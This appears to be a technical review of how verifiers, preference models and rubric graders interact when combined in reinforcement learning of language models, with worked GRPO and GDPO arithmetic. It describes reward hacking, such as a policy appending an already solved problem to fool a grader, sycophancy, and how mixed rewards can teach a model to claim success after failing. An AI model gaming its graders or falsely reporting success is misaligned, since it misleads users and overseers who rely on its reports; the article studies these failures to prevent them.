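# How verifiers, preference reward models and LLM rubric graders interfere when one reinforcement learning run uses all three

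## The three kinds of scorer and how one training run combines them

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a large language model. By then, the model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The adjustment makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, each complete answer or sequence of actions is a *rollout*, and anything that supplies scores is a *scorer*.

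Most scorers are one of three kinds. A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer, for instance by running tests. A *preference model* is a second neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer. A *rubric grader* is a language model that marks an answer against a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names the matching branches of the field: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from human feedback, and with rubrics as rewards.

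Developers of large models combine these kinds of scorer. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a single feedback system made of deterministic rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rules, a language model that grades against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences, used across more than 20 tasks. All of these scorers shape the same weights, but they do not all reward the same thing. A program that checks a sum scores only the result, while a preference model may also reward charming wording. It is therefore an open question whether training on such a mix makes a model give up honesty to win approval, and whether a habit of seeking approval learned in conversation carries over to tasks where the model uses tools and then reports what it did.

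### From scores to changes in the weights

Many recent runs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The older algorithm PPO trains an extra network, comparable in size to the policy, to estimate how well the policy ought to score. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, takes their average score as the standard, and gives rollout $i$ an *advantage*:

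$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage, so a candid sentence in a low-scoring answer becomes less likely along with the rest of the answer. The algorithm limits the change by clipping large steps and applying a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

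Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations compute the standard deviation in different ways, and dividing by three instead of four in the variance gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does not divide by the standard deviation, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25.

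The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division has the side effect of producing large advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the 16 are correct, each gets 1.

The formula also discards the absolute level of the scores. Four rollouts that all score 0.9 have advantages of zero, as do four that all score 0.1, so the policy learns nothing from either group. A scorer affects training only when it gives different scores to rollouts for the same prompt. One that fails every rollout has no more effect on the update than one that passes every rollout.

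### What each scorer measures, and how it goes wrong

A verifier usually checks a small part of the answer. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a study of training on several subjects at once, the maths verifier extracts the final answer from a marked box, compares it with a reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The code verifier runs the program and gives the fraction of test cases passed as the reward. Verifiers are also used for *agentic tasks*, in which the model works through many steps with tools. For software repair, *DeepSeek-V3.2* collected real problems and tests from GitHub, and kept a problem only if its known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that already passed.

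A verifier can reward or punish only what it tests. A program that passes the listed test cases earns full marks even if it crashes on other inputs, and a check of the code does not score the message in which the model describes its work. Verifiers also reject some correct answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that a mathematical answer often has many equivalent written forms, and a rigid rule may reject a correct one.

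Preference models learn from comparisons. A rater receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better, and training fits a scoring function $R$ to the choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring answer $a_1$ over $a_0$ for prompt $s$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a_1 > a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s, a_1) - R(s, a_0)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The equation has no term for truth, so if raters reliably pick the more flattering of two answers, the best-fitting $R$ rewards flattery.

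A language model can also act as the rater. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an earlier DeepSeek model to compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, presumably to keep the preference model from learning that longer is better. Their helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning that led to it.

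Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users can also favour more agreeable responses.

Rubric graders replace the overall verdict with a list. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in natural language, divided into independent parts, each of which an evaluator can check separately and reproducibly. Gunjal and colleagues turn such a list into a reward. For prompt $x$ and answer $\hat{y}$, with $k$ criteria,

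$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which they phrased positively as errors avoided, 0.9.

A rubric for a medical question might have one criterion of each type: the answer recommends urgent assessment (essential), names the likely cause (important), uses plain language (optional), and avoids unsupported claims (pitfall). The weights sum to 2.9. An answer that fails only the important criterion scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. One that fails only the essential criterion still scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66, because it gets credit for the other three. In the study, fixed weights like these turned out to be somewhat brittle, and the best results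 came from showing the grader the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifier is formally a rubric with one criterion. The practical difference is that a rubric grader uses a language model to decide whether each criterion is met, and that model reads text the policy wrote. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained on maths with rewards from a generative grader learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers. The grader evaluated the appended problem and gave a perfect score of 1.0, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. That grader judged the steps of a solution and had no written rubric, but a rubric grader also reads whatever the policy writes, so it is probably vulnerable too.

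*GLM-5* (2026), however, describes language-model graders as harder to exploit than trained outcome reward models, though noisier. The two accounts are compatible because the failure in *ScalePRM* occurred when no formatting rule forbade text after the answer.

Some scorers do not fit neatly into one of the three kinds. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer and return −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better. This scorer gives the kind of verdict a preference model gives, but it works like a rubric grader without a rubric.

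### Summed and routed rewards

A developer with several scorers can apply them all to the same answer and add up the results. These are *summed rewards*. *AutoRule* (2025) gives a compact case:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{RA} + r_{\theta} - \beta_{KL}\,\text{KL}_{\text{approx}}$$

The first term is the share of written rules that a language model judges to be satisfied, the second is the score from a preference model, and the third is the penalty for drifting from the earlier policy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also combines rubric-based, global and code-based scores into one reward. OpenAI says it rates responses by many signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and to users' liking, and that the weighting of those signals shapes the resulting model.

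The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of adding scores. A verifier and a preference model each score the same four answers to a coding question, and the two scores have equal weight.

| Rollout | Verifier | Preference model | Sum | Advantage, verifier alone | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Correct, pleasant | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
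| Wrong, very pleasant | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.48 |

The verifier gives the third rollout the same score in both cases, but the rollout's negative advantage shrinks in magnitude by four fifths. The plain correct answer's positive advantage falls by more than half. GRPO computes one advantage from the total reward, so the verifier's score affects the policy only through its contribution to that sum. Some variants normalise each reward separately before adding them, which changes the figures.

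The alternative is to send each type of prompt to its own scorer. These are *routed rewards*. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, writes the rule as a fork:

$$R^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} R^{\text{rule}} & \text{if the response is verifiable} \\ R^{\text{RM}} & \text{if the response is open-ended} \end{cases}$$

where RM stands for a reward model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* merges reasoning, agentic and general training into one stage along these lines, with rules for reasoning and agentic tasks and a grader with a separate rubric for each general prompt.

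A batch might contain an algebra problem, with answers scored by a verifier, and a request for comments on a poem, with responses scored by a preference model. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so neither scorer's scores affect the advantages computed from the other's.

The scorers still affect one another, because both groups of rollouts come from the same weights and both change them. If the algebra group pushes a weight up by 0.03 and the poem group pushes it down by 0.02, the updates partly cancel and the weight moves up by 0.01. The policy also doesn't keep separate styles for different kinds of prompt unless training gives it a reason to. If it learns to sound confident when commenting on poems because readers like confidence, it may well sound confident about algebra too.

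*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) looked directly for the first of these effects. A gradient is the list of changes, one per weight, that training on a set of examples would make. The study compared the gradients from chat prompts with those from maths prompts during mixed training, and found that they conflicted severely in some parts of the network and hardly at all in others.

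Conflict is not inevitable, however. *GLM-5* reports steady gains in mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools from one run that trained on all four. But every reward in that stage was a binary judgement of the outcome, so we can infer little from this result about mixing rewards for correctness with rewards for approval.

Real runs can both route prompts to different scorers and sum several rewards for one answer. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, rules score reasoning prompts and reward models score general prompts, with one model for helpfulness and another for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* also adds a reward to every answer for the proportion of words in the intended language. The rules and the reward models therefore affect each other only through the weights of the model being trained, while the rewards from each are combined with the language reward in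 a single advantage.

### Interference, honesty and sycophancy

*Interference* means that one scorer's presence in the run changes what the policy learns from another, for better or worse. The term covers a verifier that limits a preference model's bad influence as well as a preference model that weakens the verifier's influence.

*Honesty* means saying what the model has reason to believe, including that it failed or does not know. *Helpfulness* means serving the user's purpose. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or pleasing the user even when this goes against the truth or the user's interest. It covers more than compliments, and OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 includes validating doubts and urging impulsive actions.

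An honest answer is usually also a helpful one. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound is helped by hearing about its flaws. But a rater who sees only the conversation measures how helpful the answer seemed, and praise for the plan may seem very helpful.

If a mixed run produces a sycophantic model, the scorers may have interfered with each other, or the preference model might have produced the same sycophancy alone because it is faulty. The appended solutions in *ScalePRM* came from a fault in the grader that needed no second scorer to appear. Distinguishing interference from a faulty scorer requires training with each scorer separately as well as with both.

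Suppose that, before training, a model admits failure in 60% of the tasks it fails. Training with the verifier alone leaves the figure at 60%, and training with the preference model alone lowers it to 40%. If the mixed run also ends at 40%, the preference model's fault has carried over. If it ends at 20%, there is interference, because the mixture has done damage that neither scorer does alone. A result of 55% would also be interference, but beneficial. However, in a routed run of fixed length, each scorer handles fewer prompts than it would alone, so a weaker effect may only reflect less training with that scorer.

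Comparisons like this are expensive at the scale of a commercial model, so smaller experiments are the natural place to look. Many of these use a single kind of reward. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight processors, and in their main runs the reward came only from rubrics. Single-reward training also occurs outside small research projects. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only verifiable rewards, because every prompt in their data allowed a programmatic check. Other papers use more than one scorer. *AutoRule* adds two together, and *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* sends maths and code to verifiers and creative writing to a language-model judge. These papers count against the common claim that academic runs use one reward and therefore cannot show the interactions that arise when a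 production run uses several.

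## What the arithmetic of combined rewards implies

Developers who use several scorers on the same answer usually weight them by importance, say 1 for the verifier and 0.1 for the preference model. Under GRPO these weights can be misleading, because the algorithm adds up the weighted scores and divides by the spread of the total within the group. A scorer's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary between rollouts.

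### Effective weight

Let $w_k$ be the weight of scorer $k$ and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of its scores within one group. Let $z_{k,i}$ be the number of these standard deviations by which rollout $i$ lies above the group's average on that scorer. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}\; z_{k,i}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. The fraction in front of $z_{k,i}$ is the scorer's *effective weight*. All scorers share the same denominator, so two of them pull on the policy in the ratio of $w_1\sigma_1$ to $w_2\sigma_2$.

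In the earlier example of four invented answers to a coding question, the verifier gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The preference model gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The verifier therefore has 1.8 times the influence, although the nominal weights are equal. If the same preference model reports its scores on a scale ten times as wide, as 2, 6, 9 and 3, its ranking of the answers and the nominal weights stay the same. However, the wrong but very pleasant answer now gets the highest advantage in the group, 1.35, and the plain correct answer gets −0.96, the same as the plain wrong one.

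A verifier's spread also changes from prompt to prompt. If a share $p$ of the rollouts pass, the standard deviation of its scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 when half of them pass, 0.24 when one in 16 passes, and zero when all pass or all fail. If the preference model's spread stays constant, the verifier's influence relative to the preference model's is therefore about twice as large on a prompt the policy solves half the time as on one it solves once in 16 attempts.

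When two scorers rank the rollouts in opposite order, a small change in one scorer's weight can reverse the update. Suppose two answers pass the verifier and get 0 from the preference model, while two others fail and get 1. With a preference weight of 0.9, the totals are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the passing answers get an advantage of +1. With a weight of 1.1, they get −1.

In a routed run, where each group has only one scorer, the weight cancels completely. Multiplying every score for a poem by ten leaves the advantages of the poems unchanged. A developer who wants poems to matter less has to include fewer of them or scale down their part of the training loss. (Gradients from different prompt types may still conflict, which is a separate matter.)

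### When every rollout fails

The same cancellation can occur with summed rewards. In a hypothetical example, a policy attempts a coding task four times, and all four programs fail the hidden tests, so the verifier gives each a 0. The preference model gives 0.8 to the two answers that claim success and 0.4 to the two that admit failure.

| Rollouts | Verifier | Preference model | Total, preference weight 1 | Advantage | Total, preference weight 0.01 | Advantage |
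|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that claim success | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1 | 0.008 | +1 |
| Two that admit failure | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.004 | −1 |

With a weight of 1, the mean is 0.6 and the population standard deviation is 0.2. With a weight of 0.01, both are a hundred times smaller, and so are the distances from the mean. Any positive weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and drops out. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only when the weighted spread is about as small as that constant.)

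A run with only the verifier would have learned nothing from this group. With the preference model added, training on the group makes false claims of success more likely and admissions of failure less likely. The advantages are as large as in a group where half the programs pass. They are also exactly what the preference model would have produced alone, so its fault has its full effect here however small a weight the developer gave it.

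The result depends on the assumed gap between 0.8 and 0.4. If the preference model scored admissions higher, the policy would learn by the same arithmetic to admit failure, again at full strength, so it matters a great deal which responses preference models score higher in practice.

The preference weight matters again once a single response in the group succeeds. Suppose one of the two claims is true and its program passes. With a preference weight of 1, the true claim gets an advantage of 1.66, the false claim −0.09, and each admission −0.79, so the false claim is barely penalized. With a preference weight of 0.1, the false claim gets −0.52 and each admission −0.61, so the preference model makes only a small difference among the three failures.

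Whole groups fail more often on harder tasks. If the policy solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, a group of four rollouts fails completely 66% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 19% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, even groups of 16 fail completely 85% of the time. Most groups that fail completely therefore come from hard tasks, where a user most needs to hear that an attempt failed.

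Some training runs discard groups whose rollouts all have the same reward. A filter based on the total reward would keep the group whose rollouts all fail the verifier, because the preference model's scores make the totals differ, but a filter based on the verifier's scores alone would remove it.

### Two ways to restore the weight

A developer can skip dividing by the standard deviation, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does. The advantages in the all-fail group are then ±0.2 with a preference weight of 1 and ±0.02 with a weight of 0.1. The group still pushes the policy towards false claims, but the push is proportional to the weight and to the gap between the scores.

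The alternative is to normalise each scorer's output separately and then add the results. In the all-fail group, the verifier would contribute zero and the preference model would contribute plus or minus its weight.

| Method | Preference weight 1 | Preference weight 0.1 | Weight 0.1, with scores of 0.602 and 0.598 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then divide by the standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Add, without the division | ±0.2 | ±0.02 | ±0.0002 |
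| Normalise separately, then add | ±1 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |

The last column shows a drawback of separate normalisation. A difference of 0.004 between two preference scores may well be noise, but dividing it by an equally small standard deviation produces as large an advantage as a difference of 0.4 would. Ordinary GRPO has the same problem in the all-fail group. When some programs pass, the verifier's larger spread keeps the difference small under GRPO, but separate normalisation still enlarges it.

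Verifiers that return only 0 or 1 are mostly unaffected by this, because their scores either tie exactly or differ by a full point. Preference models return real numbers that almost never tie. After separate normalisation, a preference model therefore contributes to nearly every group, while a verifier contributes only to groups with both passes and failures. If 40% of groups have both, the preference model contributes to about two and a half times as many groups as the verifier, even with equal weights.

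### GDPO and the collapse of distinct rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from NVIDIA whose central idea is separate normalisation. The paper starts from a small example with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, there are six possible pairs of totals. GRPO maps (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) to the same advantages, −0.7071 and +0.7071, and maps the three ties to zero. (The figures are 0.7071 and not 1 because they are calculated with the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.) A rollout that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward.

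Without the division, (0,1) gives ±0.5 and (0,2) gives ±1.0, so the two cases differ. But Liu and colleagues found that with more rollouts or more rewards, dropping the division only slightly increases the number of distinct outcomes.

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), computes an advantage for each reward $k$ and rollout $j$ of prompt $i$, and then adds these advantages with weights:

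$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}_j\, r_k^{(i,j)}}{\text{std}_j\, r_k^{(i,j)}}, \qquad A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k} w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$$

It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of $A_{\text{sum}}$ over the entire batch of prompts, which keeps update sizes stable as the number of rewards grows. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge. With equal weights, (0,1) becomes ±0.7071 and (0,2) becomes ±1.4142 before the batch step.

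With a preference weight of 0.1, GDPO gives the all-fail group small advantages relative to groups where the verifier distinguishes the rollouts. But the batch step then divides all advantages by the batch's standard deviation, so if every group in the batch failed completely, the advantages would return to ±1.

Another example in the paper does not work as described. Three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each has a total of 1. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO assigns non-zero advantages here, where GRPO assigns zeros. But GDPO's standardised scores for the two rewards are exact opposites, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so with equal weights they also sum to zero.

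With equal weights, GDPO also gives the same advantages, ±0.7071, to a pair of rollouts that differs only in correctness and a pair that differs only in pleasantness. But a developer can shrink the second pair's advantages by lowering the weight on pleasantness, which would not work under GRPO.

### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, mathematics and code. Programs computed all the rewards, so the experiments tested combinations of verifiers and provide no direct evidence about preference models.

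The tool-calling experiment used versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the correct format. The other ranged from −3 to 3, based on a comparison of the model's tool calls with the correct ones. Averaged over five runs on a public test of function calling, the smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model's accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO.

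GRPO without the division did much worse on format than ordinary GRPO. The small model's accuracy was similar, at 29.3%, but it never produced the correct format, which it had done 4.7% of the time before training. The paper attributes this to instability, but the cause may instead be the difference in scale. Without the division, a difference in format alone produces advantages no larger than those from a small difference in correctness, whereas ordinary GRPO enlarges them to full size. If so, the same amplification that strengthens a preference model's reward for flattery when every answer in a group fails also let the small model learn the format under ordinary GRPO.

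The maths experiments used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives results in per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the length limit before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
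| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO for all three models, but all three ended below their starting accuracy on this test. On four other maths benchmarks, training usually raised accuracy, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead of GDPO. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 85.2% with GRPO and 84.3% with GDPO on AMC, another competition. GDPO beat GRPO more consistently on keeping to the length limit than on accuracy.

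The training curves show that the easy reward, length, dominated early in training. With either method, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. The correctness score then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

Lowering the weight on length did little to prevent this. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. The share of over-long AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5 under either method, and it clearly rose only at 0.25.

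Cancelling weights can explain part of this under GRPO, because length alone decides the advantages in a group where every answer is wrong. They cannot explain why GDPO had the same trouble. The more general reason seems to be that a policy can shorten almost any answer, including many it cannot make correct, so it can raise its length reward on almost every prompt. A reward for pleasantness may be similarly easy to raise, because a model can sound confident about a program without fixing it.

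### Conditioning one reward on another

A more reliable remedy was to withhold the easy reward until the answer had earned the hard one. With a threshold $t$ that the developer chooses, the easy reward becomes

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = g \cdot r_{\text{easy}}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the hard reward reaches $t$ and 0 if it falls short.

When the maths experiments gave the length reward only to correct answers, DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. Its share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of over-long answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect, as lowering it steadily increased the number of long answers.

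Liu and colleagues kept the conditioned length reward when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems. With rewards for length and for the share of tests passed, the model trained with GDPO passed 65.8% of tests on the CodeContests benchmark, and the one trained with GRPO passed 63.2%. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, both models passed 65.6%, but the GDPO model gave fewer over-long answers (15.8% against 19.3%) and wrote fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%).

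Conditioning on the verifier sets every preference score in the all-fail group to zero, so the group no longer trains the policy to claim success. But it would also remove any reward for honestly admitting failure. If a rubric criterion such as "states clearly that the tests failed" counts only when the tests pass, a response can never earn it in the case it was written for. Conditioning on a verifier therefore suits rewards for style and brevity but is a poor choice for rewarding honesty about failure.

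### Separate normalisation with other kinds of score

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of image captions, provides evidence from scores that are not programmatic checks. Language models graded each caption for correctness, coverage of a reference caption and writing quality. These scores vary continuously, so exact ties are rare, but GRPO still loses information because it gives the same advantage to every combination of the three scores with the same total.

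On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 43.3. Training with separately normalised scores raised this to 52.0, while training with ordinary GRPO on the summed scores, using the same graders and nominal weights, lowered it to 38.0. Ye and colleagues also made the reward for writing quality conditional on the caption being between half and twice as long as the reference.

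Normalising the scorers separately did not correct a badly specified one. The full method counted a statement as correct only if it referred to something a person could point to in the image. Without this requirement, the score fell to 39.2 even with separate normalisation, and the model filled its captions with fluent remarks about harmony and the beauty of nature.

In *Two is better than one* (May 2026), Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues measured the imbalance inside the updates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths without reference answers. One reward measured how many of the seven sampled answers to a problem agreed, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The other measured the policy's certainty about its next tokens. Both had a nominal weight of 0.5.

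They split the training loss into one part per reward and computed how strongly each part pushed on the probabilities of the tokens the policy had written. When they added the raw scores before normalising, the push from certainty was 10 to 20 times as strong as the push from agreement throughout training. They attribute the gap to the ratio of the two standard deviations, as the formula for effective weight predicts. When they normalised the scores separately, the two pushes were similar in size, with agreement slightly stronger.

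Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% without it. By step 280, it was 67.2% with separate normalisation and 46.5% without. Each result comes from a single run, and neither reward is a verifier or a preference model. The diagnostic also measures how strongly each reward influences training, but not whether the rewards push in opposite directions. Still, the diagnostic is direct evidence that rewards with equal weights can differ tenfold in influence.

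Joarder and colleagues also observed beneficial interference between rewards. A model trained only for certainty learned to repeat a short, confident template that never reached an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. Training only for agreement also brought accuracy to zero, because the sampled answers converged on the same result whether or not it was right. With both rewards, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, because an empty template received no reward for agreement. Accuracy still collapsed by step 260. Training remained stable to the end, at step 340, only when they added a penalty on a small fraction of tokens.

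### Protecting the more important reward

Normalising each reward separately can increase a preference model's influence as well as reduce it. In the invented coding group, the preference model's scores have a smaller spread than the verifier's, so giving both the same spread increases the preference model's influence. The advantage of the wrong but very pleasant answer rises from −0.21 under GRPO to +0.46, while that of the plain correct answer falls from +0.42 to −0.10. Training would then make the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely, even though both scorers have the same weight.

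In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (October 2026), Yuan, Diao and colleagues use the term *advantage priority inversion* for cases where the less important, or auxiliary, reward opposes the primary one and has the larger weighted advantage. Reducing the auxiliary weight makes inversions rarer but cannot rule them out, because the size of the advantages varies from rollout to rollout. Yuan and colleagues also object to conditioned rewards because these discard useful differences among answers that fail the primary test.

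Their rule normalises both rewards separately and then treats agreement and conflict differently. If the primary advantage $A_{\text{pri}}$ and the auxiliary advantage $A_{\text{aux}}$ have the same sign, or either is zero, the rule adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the auxiliary one. If they have opposite signs, the result is

$$A_{\text{agg}} = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}| + \epsilon}\right)\right]$$

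where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the bracket is always positive. A conflicting auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage almost to nothing but cannot reverse it. The method then normalises the results within the group once more. This can shift an individual advantage across zero, but an answer that the primary reward favours always stays ahead of one it disfavours.

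The table shows the result of applying each method to the invented group, with the verifier as the primary scorer and all weights equal to 1. The figures for separate normalisation are from before the batch step.

| Rollout | Add, then normalise | Normalise separately | Preference score only if correct | Priority-preserving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
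| Correct, pleasant | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Wrong, very pleasant | −0.21 | 0.46 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| Wrong, plain | −1.48 | −1.73 | −0.98 | −1.50 |

The priority-preserving rule ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones, but it barely discourages the wrong and very pleasant answer. Conditioning discourages that answer much more, so a developer who mainly fears persuasive errors would prefer conditioning in this group.

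Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths with correctness as the primary reward and an 8,000-token limit as the auxiliary one, using four rollouts per problem. With their rule, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 59.9%, against 51.0% for GRPO, 50.9% for GDPO and 53.4% before training. Their rule kept 87.6% of answers within the length limit, against 81.2% for GRPO and 77.6% for GDPO. Some of the benchmarks are very small (each AIME set has 30 problems), but the accuracy gain also appeared when they sampled five answers per problem, with 60.0% for their rule, 52.5% for GRPO and 52.3% for GDPO. In that test, however, their rule kept fewer answers within the limit than GRPO did, 89.9% against 96.9%.

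These results also weaken the case for GDPO as a general improvement, since it was no more accurate than GRPO. The model, length limit and number of rollouts all differed from those in the NVIDIA experiments, and any of these might explain the discrepancy.

In a tool-use test where the auxiliary reward was for making fewer calls, accuracy was 89.9% with the priority-preserving rule, 87.7% with GRPO and 86.9% with GDPO. Yuan and colleagues also trained models that handle images, with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. They report better safety with helpfulness largely preserved. This test is closer than a length limit is to a conflict between approval and a stricter standard, though it does not test honesty.

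The rule gives no protection when every rollout fails. Its guarantee requires a nonzero primary advantage, and the verifier's advantages are all zero in an all-fail group. The auxiliary advantages then pass through in full, as $\alpha$ times ±1 in the example with two claims of success and two admissions of failure. The final normalisation within the group cancels $\alpha$, so the claims again get +1 and the admissions −1. Yuan and colleagues filtered out groups without effective variation in reward, which would solve the problem only if the filter checked the verifier's scores separately. Without such a filter, a preference model that favours confident claims would teach the policy to report success after failing, whereas a length reward would only teach it to write shorter wrong answers.

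## Experiments that give different prompts different scorers

Routing each type of prompt to its own scorer removes the danger of the all-fail group, because a preference model that never scores responses to coding prompts cannot reward a false claim that the code works. The scorers can then interfere only through the shared weights of the model being trained, and several research teams have tried to measure this interference.

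### A verifier for maths and a preference model for chat

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, by researchers at Baidu and the University of Alberta, comes closest to a production mixture. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and about 8,000 prompts each for maths, chat and instruction following. A maths answer earned a reward only if it matched the reference exactly and followed the required format. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open preference model, scored chat replies. For instruction following, a program scored each answer by the share of the prompt's constraints it met, such as "do not use commas".

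The team trained models on one domain, on two domains in sequence, and on batches that were half maths and half chat. In the mixed runs, the policy saw each domain's prompts twice, as it did in the single-domain runs. If a mixed run does worse than a single-domain run, the cause therefore can't be less training with one of the scorers.

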